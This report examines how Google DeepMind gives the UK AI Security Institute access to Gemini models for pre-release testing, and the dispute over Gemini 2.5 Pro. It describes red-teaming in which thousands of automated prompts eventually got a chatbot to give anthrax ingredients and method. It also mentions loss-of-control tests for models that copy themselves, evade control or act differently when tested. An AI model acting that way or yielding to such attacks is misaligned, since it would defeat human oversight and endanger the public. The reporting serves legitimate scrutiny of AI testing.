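# Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute: model access, joint research and the question of independence

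## The institute, the company and what testing before release means

Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory headquartered in London, builds Google's Gemini models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the UK government, tests such models for severe risks but has no legal power to demand access to them. Google DeepMind therefore decides whether AISI gets access to a model, how early and in what form.

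MPs regard this as a weakness. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. It says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI gets a new model before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anything happens when public and company assessments of a model differ. The committee wants a new regulator with powers to delay or prohibit a release. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, this regulator would be separate from AISI, which would continue to supply technical evidence. Twelve days later, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had asked AI companies to be transparent,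 without requiring it, and had offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

### The institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of three AI companies at Downing Street: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. A New York Times feature that The Indian Express carried in May 2026 traces AISI to that meeting. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even his guests, and he told the newspaper that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework." On this account, Hassabis, whose company AISI now tests, helped persuade the government that it needed a tester. Sunak announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park, where companies also first promised access to their models.

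The AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. The government published the speech announcing the change as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. Kyle said the staff worked on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and the ways in which AI could undermine human control. They were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. He also announced a team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office, and a collaboration with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The change moved AISI closer to the security side of government but gave it no new authority over companies, and Kyle reassured them that testing was no barrier to market access.

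The AI Security Institute says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, though the New York Times feature counted roughly 100 employees in all. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times. The institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, around an eighth of AISI's budget, as the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

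Burnham abolished AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, when he took office in July 2026, and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, as Raconteur reported in *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* The department had signed a wider agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

Four lines of AISI's work matter most for its dealings with Google DeepMind. In cybersecurity, testers measure how far a model can carry out an attack by itself. One exercise is a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. In chemistry and biology, they test whether a model gives useful help towards making a weapon. In their work on safeguards, they largely try to defeat the training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from giving dangerous help. Researchers working on loss of control study whether a model can copy itself,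 carry out AI research unaided or evade attempts to control it, and whether it behaves differently when it detects a test.

Kyle said in February 2025 that attacks could evade the safeguards of every model AISI had tested. More than a year later, the New York Times feature reported major safety gaps in every leading model tested, including Gemini. Loss of control has meanwhile become a higher priority. AISI's directors wrote to Burnham in November 2026 that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

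### A test, step by step

Pre-deployment access means that an outside tester gets a model before the public can use it. The term leaves many details unspecified. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published in October 2024, discusses which systems to test, when, and for which risks. AISI offered these thoughts as conversation starters, not recommendations, as Tom Whittaker noted in *Evaluating frontier AI systems*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon.

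The company first chooses which version to hand over. Developers save a series of versions, or checkpoints, as they train a model, and training between checkpoints can add abilities or change how often the model refuses requests. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's own rules for detecting and handling severe risks, checkpoints count as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. This convention is sensible for a developer, but it means that "AISI tested this model" can be true even if AISI never saw the version that went on sale.

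Then the company decides how much access to the model the tester gets. At the most limited level, the tester uses what a customer will get, with all filters (separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers) running. With more access, the tester can use the model with the filters off, or a version without the training that makes a model refuse requests. At the highest level, the tester can read the chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before its answer), retrain the model, or study internal documents and the weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned).

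Testing a model with its filters on shows how hard it is for an attacker to get dangerous help. The tester needs the filters off to learn how much help the model can give, which matters if someone later finds a way round them or steals the weights. A tester who has only the filtered version and gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards hid it.

Outside testers generally work with limited access, technical information and time. It is not entirely clear how far these limits apply to AISI. It advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but the New York Times feature reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both may be right if companies discuss their methods in general but withhold details of particular models, or if some companies are more open than others.

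The tester then gives the model sets of expert questions in chemistry and biology, which are quick to run and score. Agent tests take longer because the tester gives the model tools, such as a web browser, and a goal that needs many steps. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, also planned to study "counterfactual impact", meaning how much more a malicious person could do with the model than without it. Staff test safeguards by red-teaming, which means playing the attacker. In one session that the New York Times watched, a chatbot refused to list the ingredients for an anthrax weapon. The team then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave both the ingredients and the method. The same team took about six hours to break the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot.

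AISI gives its findings to the company. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said developers then try to fix the problem and report back. AISI also works with Britain's national security agencies, and it shares some research only with certain government bodies and companies. techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade association, explained early on that AISI would publish only parts of its results and would keep its methods confidential so that nobody could prepare a model for the test.

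AISI has no vote in the final decision to release a model. techUK described AISI's evaluations as early warnings of potential harm, not as certification that a system is "safe" or "unsafe". At Google, an internal governance function decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the Framework, it may consider what rival models already offer. If they are equally capable and less well protected, Google can reason that releasing its own model adds little danger. AISI's findings can inform that judgement, but Google decides how much weight to give them.

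### Why the starting date matters

Suppose AISI needs one week for its first tests and another to confirm and write up a serious weakness. The company then needs two weeks to build and check a fix, and AISI needs one more to attack the fixed version. The work takes five weeks regardless of when it starts.

| Stage | Time needed | Finished, if testing starts six weeks before launch | Finished, if testing starts one week before launch |
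|---|---|---|---|
| First tests | 1 week | 5 weeks before launch | Launch day |
| Confirmation and write-up | 1 week | 4 weeks before | 1 week after |
| Repair by the company | 2 weeks | 2 weeks before | 3 weeks after |
| Attack on the repaired version | 1 week | 1 week before | 4 weeks after |

The early start lets the company release the repaired model to the public with a week to spare. If testing starts late, the public uses the weak version for at least three weeks, unless the company postpones a launch that it has probably already scheduled and perhaps announced.

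A late test still has some value. Six hours can be enough to find a hole, as the OpenAI case shows, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten a filter after launch. The main drawback of starting late is that it leaves little time for repairs before launch. It also makes a clean result less informative, because finding nothing in one week is weaker evidence of safety than finding nothing in six weeks. But the earlier the test begins, the more the model may change afterwards. The best arrangement would probably be an early start with a shorter second test on the final version, though the company would have to do more than for either test alone.

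### What Google's own rules require

Google published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The framework centres on Critical Capability Levels, levels of ability at which a model could, without countermeasures, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google's staff test how close it comes to each level. Google fully assesses a later version only if it is materially more capable, in a way that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. If a model reaches a critical level, Google must also write a safety case, an argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

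Google makes only limited commitments to outside testing. It undertakes to involve external parties "where required or appropriate", and elsewhere writes that it "may engage" outsiders, including governments, "where appropriate". Some rules abroad, such as the EU's code of practice, set expectations about access for outside evaluators. British law requires nothing of the kind, so in Britain Google decides when outside involvement is appropriate. In the one passage on telling governments about danger, Google "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The Framework does not name AISI, set a minimum period for outside tests or specify a level of access, so Google could release a Gemini model that AISI had never seen and still comply with it fully.

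### What counts as evidence of a test

Google reports its safety work in a model card, a short document on a model's abilities, limits and tests, and at greater length in an FSF report, which gives the results against the Framework. Google is well placed to know whether and when AISI received a model, but it also chooses how to describe that access. The common industry phrase "early access" does not specify how early the access was or which version the tester had. Such a statement is good evidence that an outsider had the model, but poor evidence that the test was thorough.

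In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was "now" evaluating the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon, as reported in The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. His statement carries the government's authority and confirms that AISI was testing that model, but it does not establish when the test began. Narayan was also describing technical work done by others, and he had a political reason to show that Britain still had access.

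The AI Security Institute's own publications are the best evidence of what testers ran and found. The institute published pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 a month later, and it conducted both jointly with its American counterpart. Press reports can reveal what neither the institute nor the company wants to publish, but they are only as reliable as their sources. A named official or a document is stronger evidence than an anonymous briefing, and five newspapers carrying the same agency story count as one report.

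When a model card omits the AI Security Institute (AISI), Google has not documented a test there, but AISI may still have run one. The institute has written that it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. In May 2024 it disclosed that it had tested a frontier model before deployment, but did not name the model. The omission is not evidence of a secret test either, and a company that wants credit for outside scrutiny can usually ask the tester for permission to mention it.

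## The access promised in 2023 and 2024, and the first tests

Google DeepMind promised the British government access to its models before either AISI or Gemini existed. It made or joined three voluntary commitments, in June 2023, November 2023 and May 2024. None has a public text that obliges Google to give AISI a particular model by a particular date.

### June 2023: "early or priority access"

On 12 June 2023, five months before the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak (2023) said in his *PM London Tech Week speech* that the government was working with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He said the three had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes", which would help to build better evaluations and help the government understand the opportunities and risks of these systems.

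Sunak did not say which models he meant, how long before a launch the government would get them, or whether its researchers could switch off the filters. Because the promise was for early or priority access, a company could arguably keep it without ever showing the government an unreleased model. Early access suggests access before the public, but priority access might mean only being first in line for a product already on sale. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted a week after the speech that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

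The company chiefs may have agreed to more in private than Sunak announced in public. Time magazine later reported, drawing on two people with knowledge of his meeting with the chiefs, that he got each of them to agree to *prerelease* access to their latest models. A new task force of British officials would test the models for dangers. But there appears to be no published text of the agreement, and the government had no legal means to enforce it.

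### November 2023: the Bletchley Park statement

The summit produced *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement dated 2 November 2023 in which the UK government, as host, recorded what the participants had concluded about testing. The participants were the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, together with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

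They recognised the importance of collaborating "on testing the next generation" of models against critical national security, safety and societal risks. They acknowledged that developers and governments should ensure that the risks of new models are "rigorously assessed before and after they are deployed". Developers accepted responsibility for designing and running safety tests, and governments recognised their increasing role in making sure that external evaluations take place.

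For Google, the statement was an endorsement of outside testing in principle. It does not commit any company to hand over a model, and it sets no notice period or level of access. It also leaves open which government should test Gemini. The governments' role covers models "developed within their countries", but Google DeepMind is based in London and its parent company is in California, so officials in either country could reasonably have claimed Gemini as a domestic model. The closing passage describes a "shared ambition" to put the outcomes into practice, which no one could enforce.

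Many people nevertheless took the statement for a firm deal. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, wrote of a "landmark new agreement" with signatories, under which government officials would examine the companies' models. The UK government's own announcement was more careful and closer to the text, saying the participants had agreed that governments have a role in seeing that external testing occurs. Google DeepMind went a little further than the statement. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* names it among those that had agreed to partner with the new body, though a partnership might not include access to unreleased models.

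AISI's first milestone was to build its evaluation process in time for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024. Google launched the first Gemini models about a month after the summit, when AISI is unlikely to have had a settled process for testing them.

### May 2024: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Companies made their most detailed promises at the next summit, in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google (written as "Google / Google DeepMind"), G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

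The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024, the summit's opening day. Some press accounts from 2025 wrongly date the commitments to February, possibly because the government updated the page on 7 February 2025 to add more companies.

Google undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the following summit, in France. It would assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If it could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". The archive copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the full wording, and it is much looser on outside testing than on the company's own work:

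- In assessing risk, companies should consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". The external evaluators might be independent third parties, the company's "home government", or other bodies that its government deems appropriate.
- Companies should share with trusted actors, again "as appropriate", the more detailed information that they cannot publish.
- They should explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models.

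The text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. The archive copy lists the signatory as Google, so the home government is presumably that of the United States. AISI could still take part as an independent evaluator, or as a body that the US government considers suitable, but the commitments don't entitle it to access a Gemini model in its own right. The words "if at all" mean that a company could meet the point on explanation by stating that no government had been involved. Companies separately affirmed that they would carry out "internal and external red-teaming" for severe threats, though they could choose the external team themselves.

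The commitments have no inspector and no penalty, and signatories may change their approach if they explain the change publicly. Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, welcomed the commitments, saying they would help establish "important best practices". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, also welcomed them but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. British politicians later accused Google of breaking the commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

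Publicity was the main remaining source of pressure, and it works only if outsiders can tell when a company has broken a commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies and concluded that discretionary language limits what regulators can verify. It suggested that the frameworks might be better understood as tools for companies' internal work on risk than as a means of external accountability. The Seoul text has the same problem, since it is hard to prove that a company failed to do something "as appropriate".

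### Gemini 1.0 and 1.5

When Google launched Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, it said it was in discussions with AISI, according to City AM's *Google releases new AI model Gemini*. At the time, Google was holding back the upgrade to its Bard chatbot in the UK and Europe, pending regulatory approval. AISI had no power to grant that approval, so the delay is not evidence that AISI was testing Gemini.

The best evidence of early access concerns Gemini Ultra 1.0, then Google's most powerful model. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that AISI had begun testing existing models and had access to unreleased ones such as Gemini Ultra, according to a short summary in The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. Google released Ultra widely the same week as the report, judging by the date in Kahn (2024), *Google unveils a more capable Gemini Pro AI*.

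If the summary is accurate, AISI had Ultra before the public did, but this could have been by two months or by two days. The summary also says that AISI was *testing* existing models and had *access* to unreleased ones, so it may not have finished, or even started, testing Ultra by the launch. techUK's *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, an account of AISI's progress from about this time, says that pre-deployment testing had started, which makes a test of Ultra more plausible but does not confirm it.

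Most of the Financial Times story was about friction over the tests. Gale (2024) relayed in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* that the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found a fault. The government answered that it would share findings with developers "as appropriate" and would expect them to deal with any risks before launching, according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. OpenAI and Meta declined to comment. Google DeepMind said that it was working with AISI on robust evaluations and on best practices for the sector, which confirms that the two were in contact but does not show what AISI had received.

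Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February 2024. Oriol Vinyals, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, took questions from reporters and said that Google was complying with its promises to the British and American governments. Kahn reported that Vinyals did not specify whether AISI had evaluated 1.5 Pro or any other Gemini model. Kahn also described one of the promises as an agreement to share information about the companies' internal safety testing. Google could keep that promise by sharing its own results, which are less useful to a tester than a model the tester can attack.

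Google let some outside groups test Gemini 1.5 Pro. For several weeks they had access to a version from February 2024 through a chat window and a programming interface, and they could turn the safety filters down or off. But there appears to be no public statement that AISI tested Gemini 1.5, either as one of these groups or separately.

### The reports of spring 2024

In spring 2024 Politico reported that AISI had been unable to get some companies' models for testing before release. In *Safety first?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the effects of AI on society, cites reporting from this time that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models.

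That leaves one developer that had provided it. Google DeepMind is a natural candidate, given the earlier report about Gemini Ultra, but this is an inference, because access to Ultra in February would not show that AISI also had Google's latest model in the spring. Google DeepMind does not seem to have replied publicly to the Politico story, and its comment to the Financial Times came before that story.

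The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee responded to the reports in its *Third Report* (2024), published on 28 May, a week after the Seoul commitments. The committee was "concerned" and said that the reports, if true, would undermine AISI's mission, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, linked the committee's concern to AISI's lack of power to compel access.

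The committee asked the government to publish:

- which models AISI had tested before deployment, how it had tested them, and a summary of what it had found;
- whether developers had changed a model as a result, or had declined to;
- which models AISI had been unable to get, and why, with the names of any developers that had refused.

Half a year after the Bletchley Park summit, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the parliamentary committee charged with overseeing this policy, was relying on reports for what the companies had agreed to do, and referred to "the reported agreement" there. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether it had tested all the models that the companies had agreed to provide, and got no response. A general election followed in July 2024, and the committee published the government's formal reply on 10 January 2025 in its *1st Special Report*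 (2025).

### Totals without names

Officials have been more willing to say how many models they tested than which ones. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published in the week of the Seoul summit, its chair wrote that AISI had seen "real engagement" from leading companies on pre-deployment testing. The only such test he mentioned was of the unnamed frontier model, a test the chancellor had already announced in the Budget earlier that year. The timing would fit Gemini Ultra, but also other companies' models. He also reported tests from April 2024 on publicly available models, which he did not name either. AISI later wrote that it had reported results for four large language models from major companies and had conducted "several" pre-deployment tests.

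By November 2024 AISI had tested sixteen models in a year, one of them from OpenAI, according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024). Officials named Google among the companies that had come forward. In October 2025 a junior minister, Narayan (2025), said in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that AISI had tested more than thirty models since November 2023. He described its work as voluntary collaboration with developers before and after deployment. Because these totals combine tests before and after deployment, they don't show whether AISI had early access to every Gemini model or to hardly any.

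Confidentiality explains only part of this. AISI's reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 show that it could name a model when the company agreed. It appears to have published nothing comparable on Gemini 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0. Google may have objected or given access too late for a report at launch, or AISI may have had other priorities. The public record is thinnest for Gemini 2.0, which Google began to release in December 2024. There seems to be no public statement from AISI or Google, and no press report, that AISI tested it before or after release.

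### Google's claim about this period

In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had worked with AISI "since its inception" to test its most capable models. The first part of this claim, that the two had worked together from the start, is well supported. Google DeepMind was a named partner when AISI launched, was in discussions with it a month later, and told a newspaper in February 2024 that the two were working together.

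There is much less evidence for the testing. For the period before Gemini 2.5, the only evidence is one second-hand report of access to one model, Gemini Ultra. Nothing public contradicts Google, since no official has named it as a company that refused. But Google's sentence would be true even if AISI had tested only a few Gemini models after their release, and a reader could easily take it to mean that AISI had tested each new flagship before release. A dated list of the models AISI received, similar to the one MPs requested in May 2024, would show which reading is right.

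## Gemini 2.5 Pro: access given after release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Five months later, it told TIME that it had given AISI the model only after the release. In the meantime, Google had not answered a direct question about AISI, and 60 British parliamentarians had accused it of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul.

| Day | Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 March | Google releases the model without a safety report |
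| 8 | 2 April | Google tells Fortune magazine that it ran internal tests before release |
| 9 | 3 April | Google tells TechCrunch that the release is "experimental" |
| 15 | 9 April | Fortune reports that Google has not answered its question about AISI |
| 22 | 16 April | Google publishes a first, short model card |
| 34 | 28 April | Google publishes a longer card, which mentions unnamed external testers |
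| 157 | 29 August | The parliamentarians' letter appears, and TIME reports that AISI got the model only after its release |

### The "experimental" label

Google launched the model as Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. On day 9, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the technology news site TechCrunch that there was no safety report because the release was "experimental". According to TIME, she said Google had already run safety tests. The aim of such a limited release was to collect feedback and improve the model before its production launch. Google would then publish a model card on the tests it had already done.

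This is a reasonable way to treat an unfinished product if few people can use it. A trial with a few thousand volunteers reveals faults that the company's staff missed, and it limits the damage if one of them is serious. But TIME reported that, days before Doshi spoke, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google said on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most capable AI systems, dates free public access even earlier, to 25 March, in the timeline in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

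The label made no difference to someone who wanted help with a cyber-attack, because a free account was enough to use the model. Google also changed the label from "Experimental" to "Preview" without changing the model. The card of 16 April describes "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", and Google explained in a footnote to a later version that this was the Experimental model of 25 March. So Google published a card for this model less than two weeks after telling TechCrunch that the card would come with the production launch.

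The label matters because Google promised in Seoul to assess risks before "deploying" a model, and the Seoul commitments do not define the word. If deployment means the production launch, Google could publish nothing in March and still be on time. AISI might even have had the model before deployment, since Google kept revising it through the spring. If deployment means public access, AISI got the model too late. The second definition seems much better for judging a safety promise, since people can misuse a model as soon as they have access to it.

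### An unanswered question

In its first response to Fortune, on day 8, Google said the model had undergone "pre-release testing". The spokesperson mentioned development evaluations, which Google runs while building a model, and assurance evaluations, which staff outside the development team run to inform the release decision. The spokesperson also said a report with more safety information was "forthcoming".

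A week later, Google had still not published a report. Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the statement also did not address whether AISI or its American counterpart had evaluated the model. They added that Google had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini, but did not say which ones or when. This supports Google's claim of long cooperation but does not show that AISI tested any of them before release.

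Google's silence was weak evidence that AISI had not had access to the model before its release. If it had, Google could have taken credit by saying so. But companies decline to answer journalists for many reasons, and in April it was still possible that AISI had tested the model confidentially.

### The two model cards

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on day 22. The file has a cover and seven numbered pages, which matches TIME's count of eight. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, counted six pages. They may have left out the cover and the last page, which holds little more than a short list of safeguards.

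Most of the card concerns training, hardware and benchmark scores, and the part on safety takes up about two pages. Google wrote that it had carried out evaluations and red-teaming "prior to release", including tests under its Frontier Safety Framework. But it gave no results from the Framework tests, which cover weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. The figures it gave cover more ordinary matters, such as how often the model broke Google's content rules in text conversations (3.6 percentage points less than Gemini 1.5 Pro). Google did not mention outside testers, and it promised to publish a report on dangerous capabilities soon.

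Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this documentation "meager". He suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests before the release and perhaps still had not. He thought it also possible that Google had finished them but would hold back the results until all its users had the model. A Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". The spokesperson said that a fuller technical report would follow once the final version was generally available, and that Google would publish such reports once per model family.

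Google's statements do not make clear whether Bankston's suspicion was right. The spokesperson had mentioned development and assurance tests but not the Framework tests. According to the first card, Google ran the Framework tests before "release", though by 16 April this could have meant the release of the Preview. In a later version of the card, Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. This suggests that Google relied at least partly on its results for the previous model, but it does not show that Google launched 2.5 Pro without testing it for severe risks.

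Google published the Framework results in an updated 17-page card on day 34, when the public had been using the model for a month. A further update, the 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), gives the results in detail. The model reached none of the critical levels, but it came close enough to one to set off an early warning.

A model reaches that level, Cyber Uplift Level 1, when it could cut the cost of a high-impact cyber-attack to a tenth or less. Google sets an alert threshold well below each critical level to give itself time to prepare, and Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the one for cyber uplift. In a new set of hacking challenges, the model solved 6 of 8 easy ones, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, which are set at the standard of an experienced professional. Google thought a revision within the next few months might reach the critical level. It said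 it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

An outside measurement before launch would have been especially useful here, because cyber-attacks are one of AISI's main subjects and Google was judging for itself how close its model was to a level that would have required stronger protection.

Google wrote that it examined chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks both internally and through "third party external testers", but it reported only the internal results. It did not say who the testers were or when they had access to the model. This left a gap on chemistry, where Google's staff had given the model multiple-choice questions but had run no open-ended expert assessment of the risks. Google said its external testers did cover chemistry, but readers could not find out what they found. AISI appears in the May version only in a footnote, as the maker of Inspect,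 a software framework on which others can run Google's hacking challenges.

Google published a longer technical report in late June (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). According to PauseAI, none of the reports Google published up to June named the external testers or stated whether a government had taken part.

### The letter and Google's reply

PauseAI had been campaigning on the matter for some time. On 30 June it demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes the demonstration as the group's biggest yet. Two months later, its British branch made the same demands in an open letter, and its volunteers emailed their MPs to ask them to sign.

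The press reported 60 parliamentary signatories to PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), and the published list now has 63. Fourteen sit in the House of Commons, and the others sit in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They include Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a peer who campaigns on digital rights. PauseAI ultimately wants a moratorium on frontier AI development, but the letter asks for much less.

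The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They complained that Google had released the model without a safety report, and that the model card published a month later was "minimal" and had no substantive detail on external evaluations. They also objected to Google's refusal to tell journalists whether AISI took part. Their account of the cards is a little unfair, since the first appeared after 22 days and the second contained detailed internal results. They rejected the defence that the release was "experimental", because a system anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

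They asked Google to:

- define deployment as the point when the public can use a model;
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models;
- state for each release which government agencies and independent groups were testing the model, and exactly when.

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also worried about other companies' conduct but had picked Google because DeepMind is based in London. He wanted regulation to replace company pledges. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but the government had since delayed its plans for a law.

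In response, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said that the company's models went through "rigorous safety checks" during development, including some by AISI and other outsiders, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google also defended its testing and reporting processes in its statement to Fortune. Taken with its April statements, its defence was that it had run its own tests before the release, that AISI did test the model and that it had kept its promises.

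Google also gave TIME some new details. It had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI and with a group of outside experts that included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but AISI received the model only after its release on 25 March. There is little reason to doubt this, because the admission weakened Google's case.

The admission also affects how to read the rest of the reply, which described checks made "as part of our development process". Most people would take that to mean before launch. Google could defend the phrase, since it was still developing the model after 25 March and issued a revised version in May. AISI's findings might have helped to improve that version, but TIME did not report when AISI received the model or what it found, so there is no way to tell whether they did. TIME also did not report whether the private testers had the model before the public did, or whether any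 American agency had it.

Google's answers named testers, which partly met the third demand, but only for this model. They did not define deployment or give a timetable for later reports.

### What the Seoul commitments forbid

The complaint about late reporting has the weakest basis in the text. According to AGORA's copy of the commitments, Google promised to provide "public transparency" on how it carries them out and to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations. Neither promise has a deadline, so Google did not break any stated term by publishing a model card on day 22 and the severe-risk results on day 34. But the delay went against what most people would have understood Google to be promising. A safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether and how to use a model, and if Google had meant to report some weeks after a launch, it could have said so in 2024.

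Google had also agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all major public releases that went beyond the state of the art, and to include its safety evaluations in them. Nolan and Kahn thought that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly fell under that pledge, but the wording they quote has no deadline either. Google was not the only company to report late. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report on Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025, and by the end of August xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July.

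Google did clearly promise to assess risks before deployment, so it would have broken that promise if it had launched the model with its severe-risk tests unfinished. Google says it ran its internal tests before release, and nobody has shown otherwise.

The critics have a stronger case about the testers. In paragraph VIII of the commitments, Google agreed to explain "how, if at all," external actors such as governments take part in assessing its models. This does not clearly oblige Google to name every private contractor, and the mention of "third party external testers" is at least a thin explanation. But it does oblige Google to explain what part governments play, and Google gave Fortune no answer on this, though it could have said that they played none.

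Google's silence for almost five months after a direct question is the clearest breach in this case. PauseAI similarly holds that Google "explicitly" violated paragraph VIII, but violated only the spirit of the promise to assess risks before deployment. Google might argue that paragraph VIII covers its general practice and not each model. That reading is possible, but it would leave the public unable to learn who had tested the model they were using. Google might also argue that this paragraph has no deadline either, but then a company could never break the promise, because it could always say that the explanation was still to come. Commercial secrecy is not a good excuse, because the exception for sensitive information is in paragraph VII, and Google was willing to name AISI in August.

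The lack of a government test before release is probably the most serious safety failing, but it may not have breached the Seoul text, which calls for external evaluations only "as appropriate". The signatories did not directly accuse Google of releasing the model without such a test, because Google had not yet said publicly when AISI got access.

Google DeepMind may also have made a stronger promise. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reported that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to open their systems to testing before deployment. If Google DeepMind was one of the four, as seems likely given what Hassabis had reportedly agreed with Sunak, it broke that agreement with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the agreement has no public text, outsiders can't check its terms, so the parliamentarians relied on the Seoul commitments, which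 are public but require less.

### The dispute over launch day

Some people who work on AI safety disliked the letter for a different reason. They thought it focused on the wrong moment, because much of the risk comes from how a company uses its own model internally. Staff may use a new model for months before release, to write code or help with AI research, and may give it access to important internal systems. If the model acted against its developers' wishes, or if someone stole it, the harm could come well before a test timed for launch day.

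They also worried that a strict launch-day deadline might lead safety staff to rush their evaluations or drop more valuable work to get a report out on time. One suggestion was to allow a month after the public release, and another was to test a company's strongest model every few months, regardless of launch dates. By the one-month standard, Google's first card was on time and the severe-risk results were three days late.

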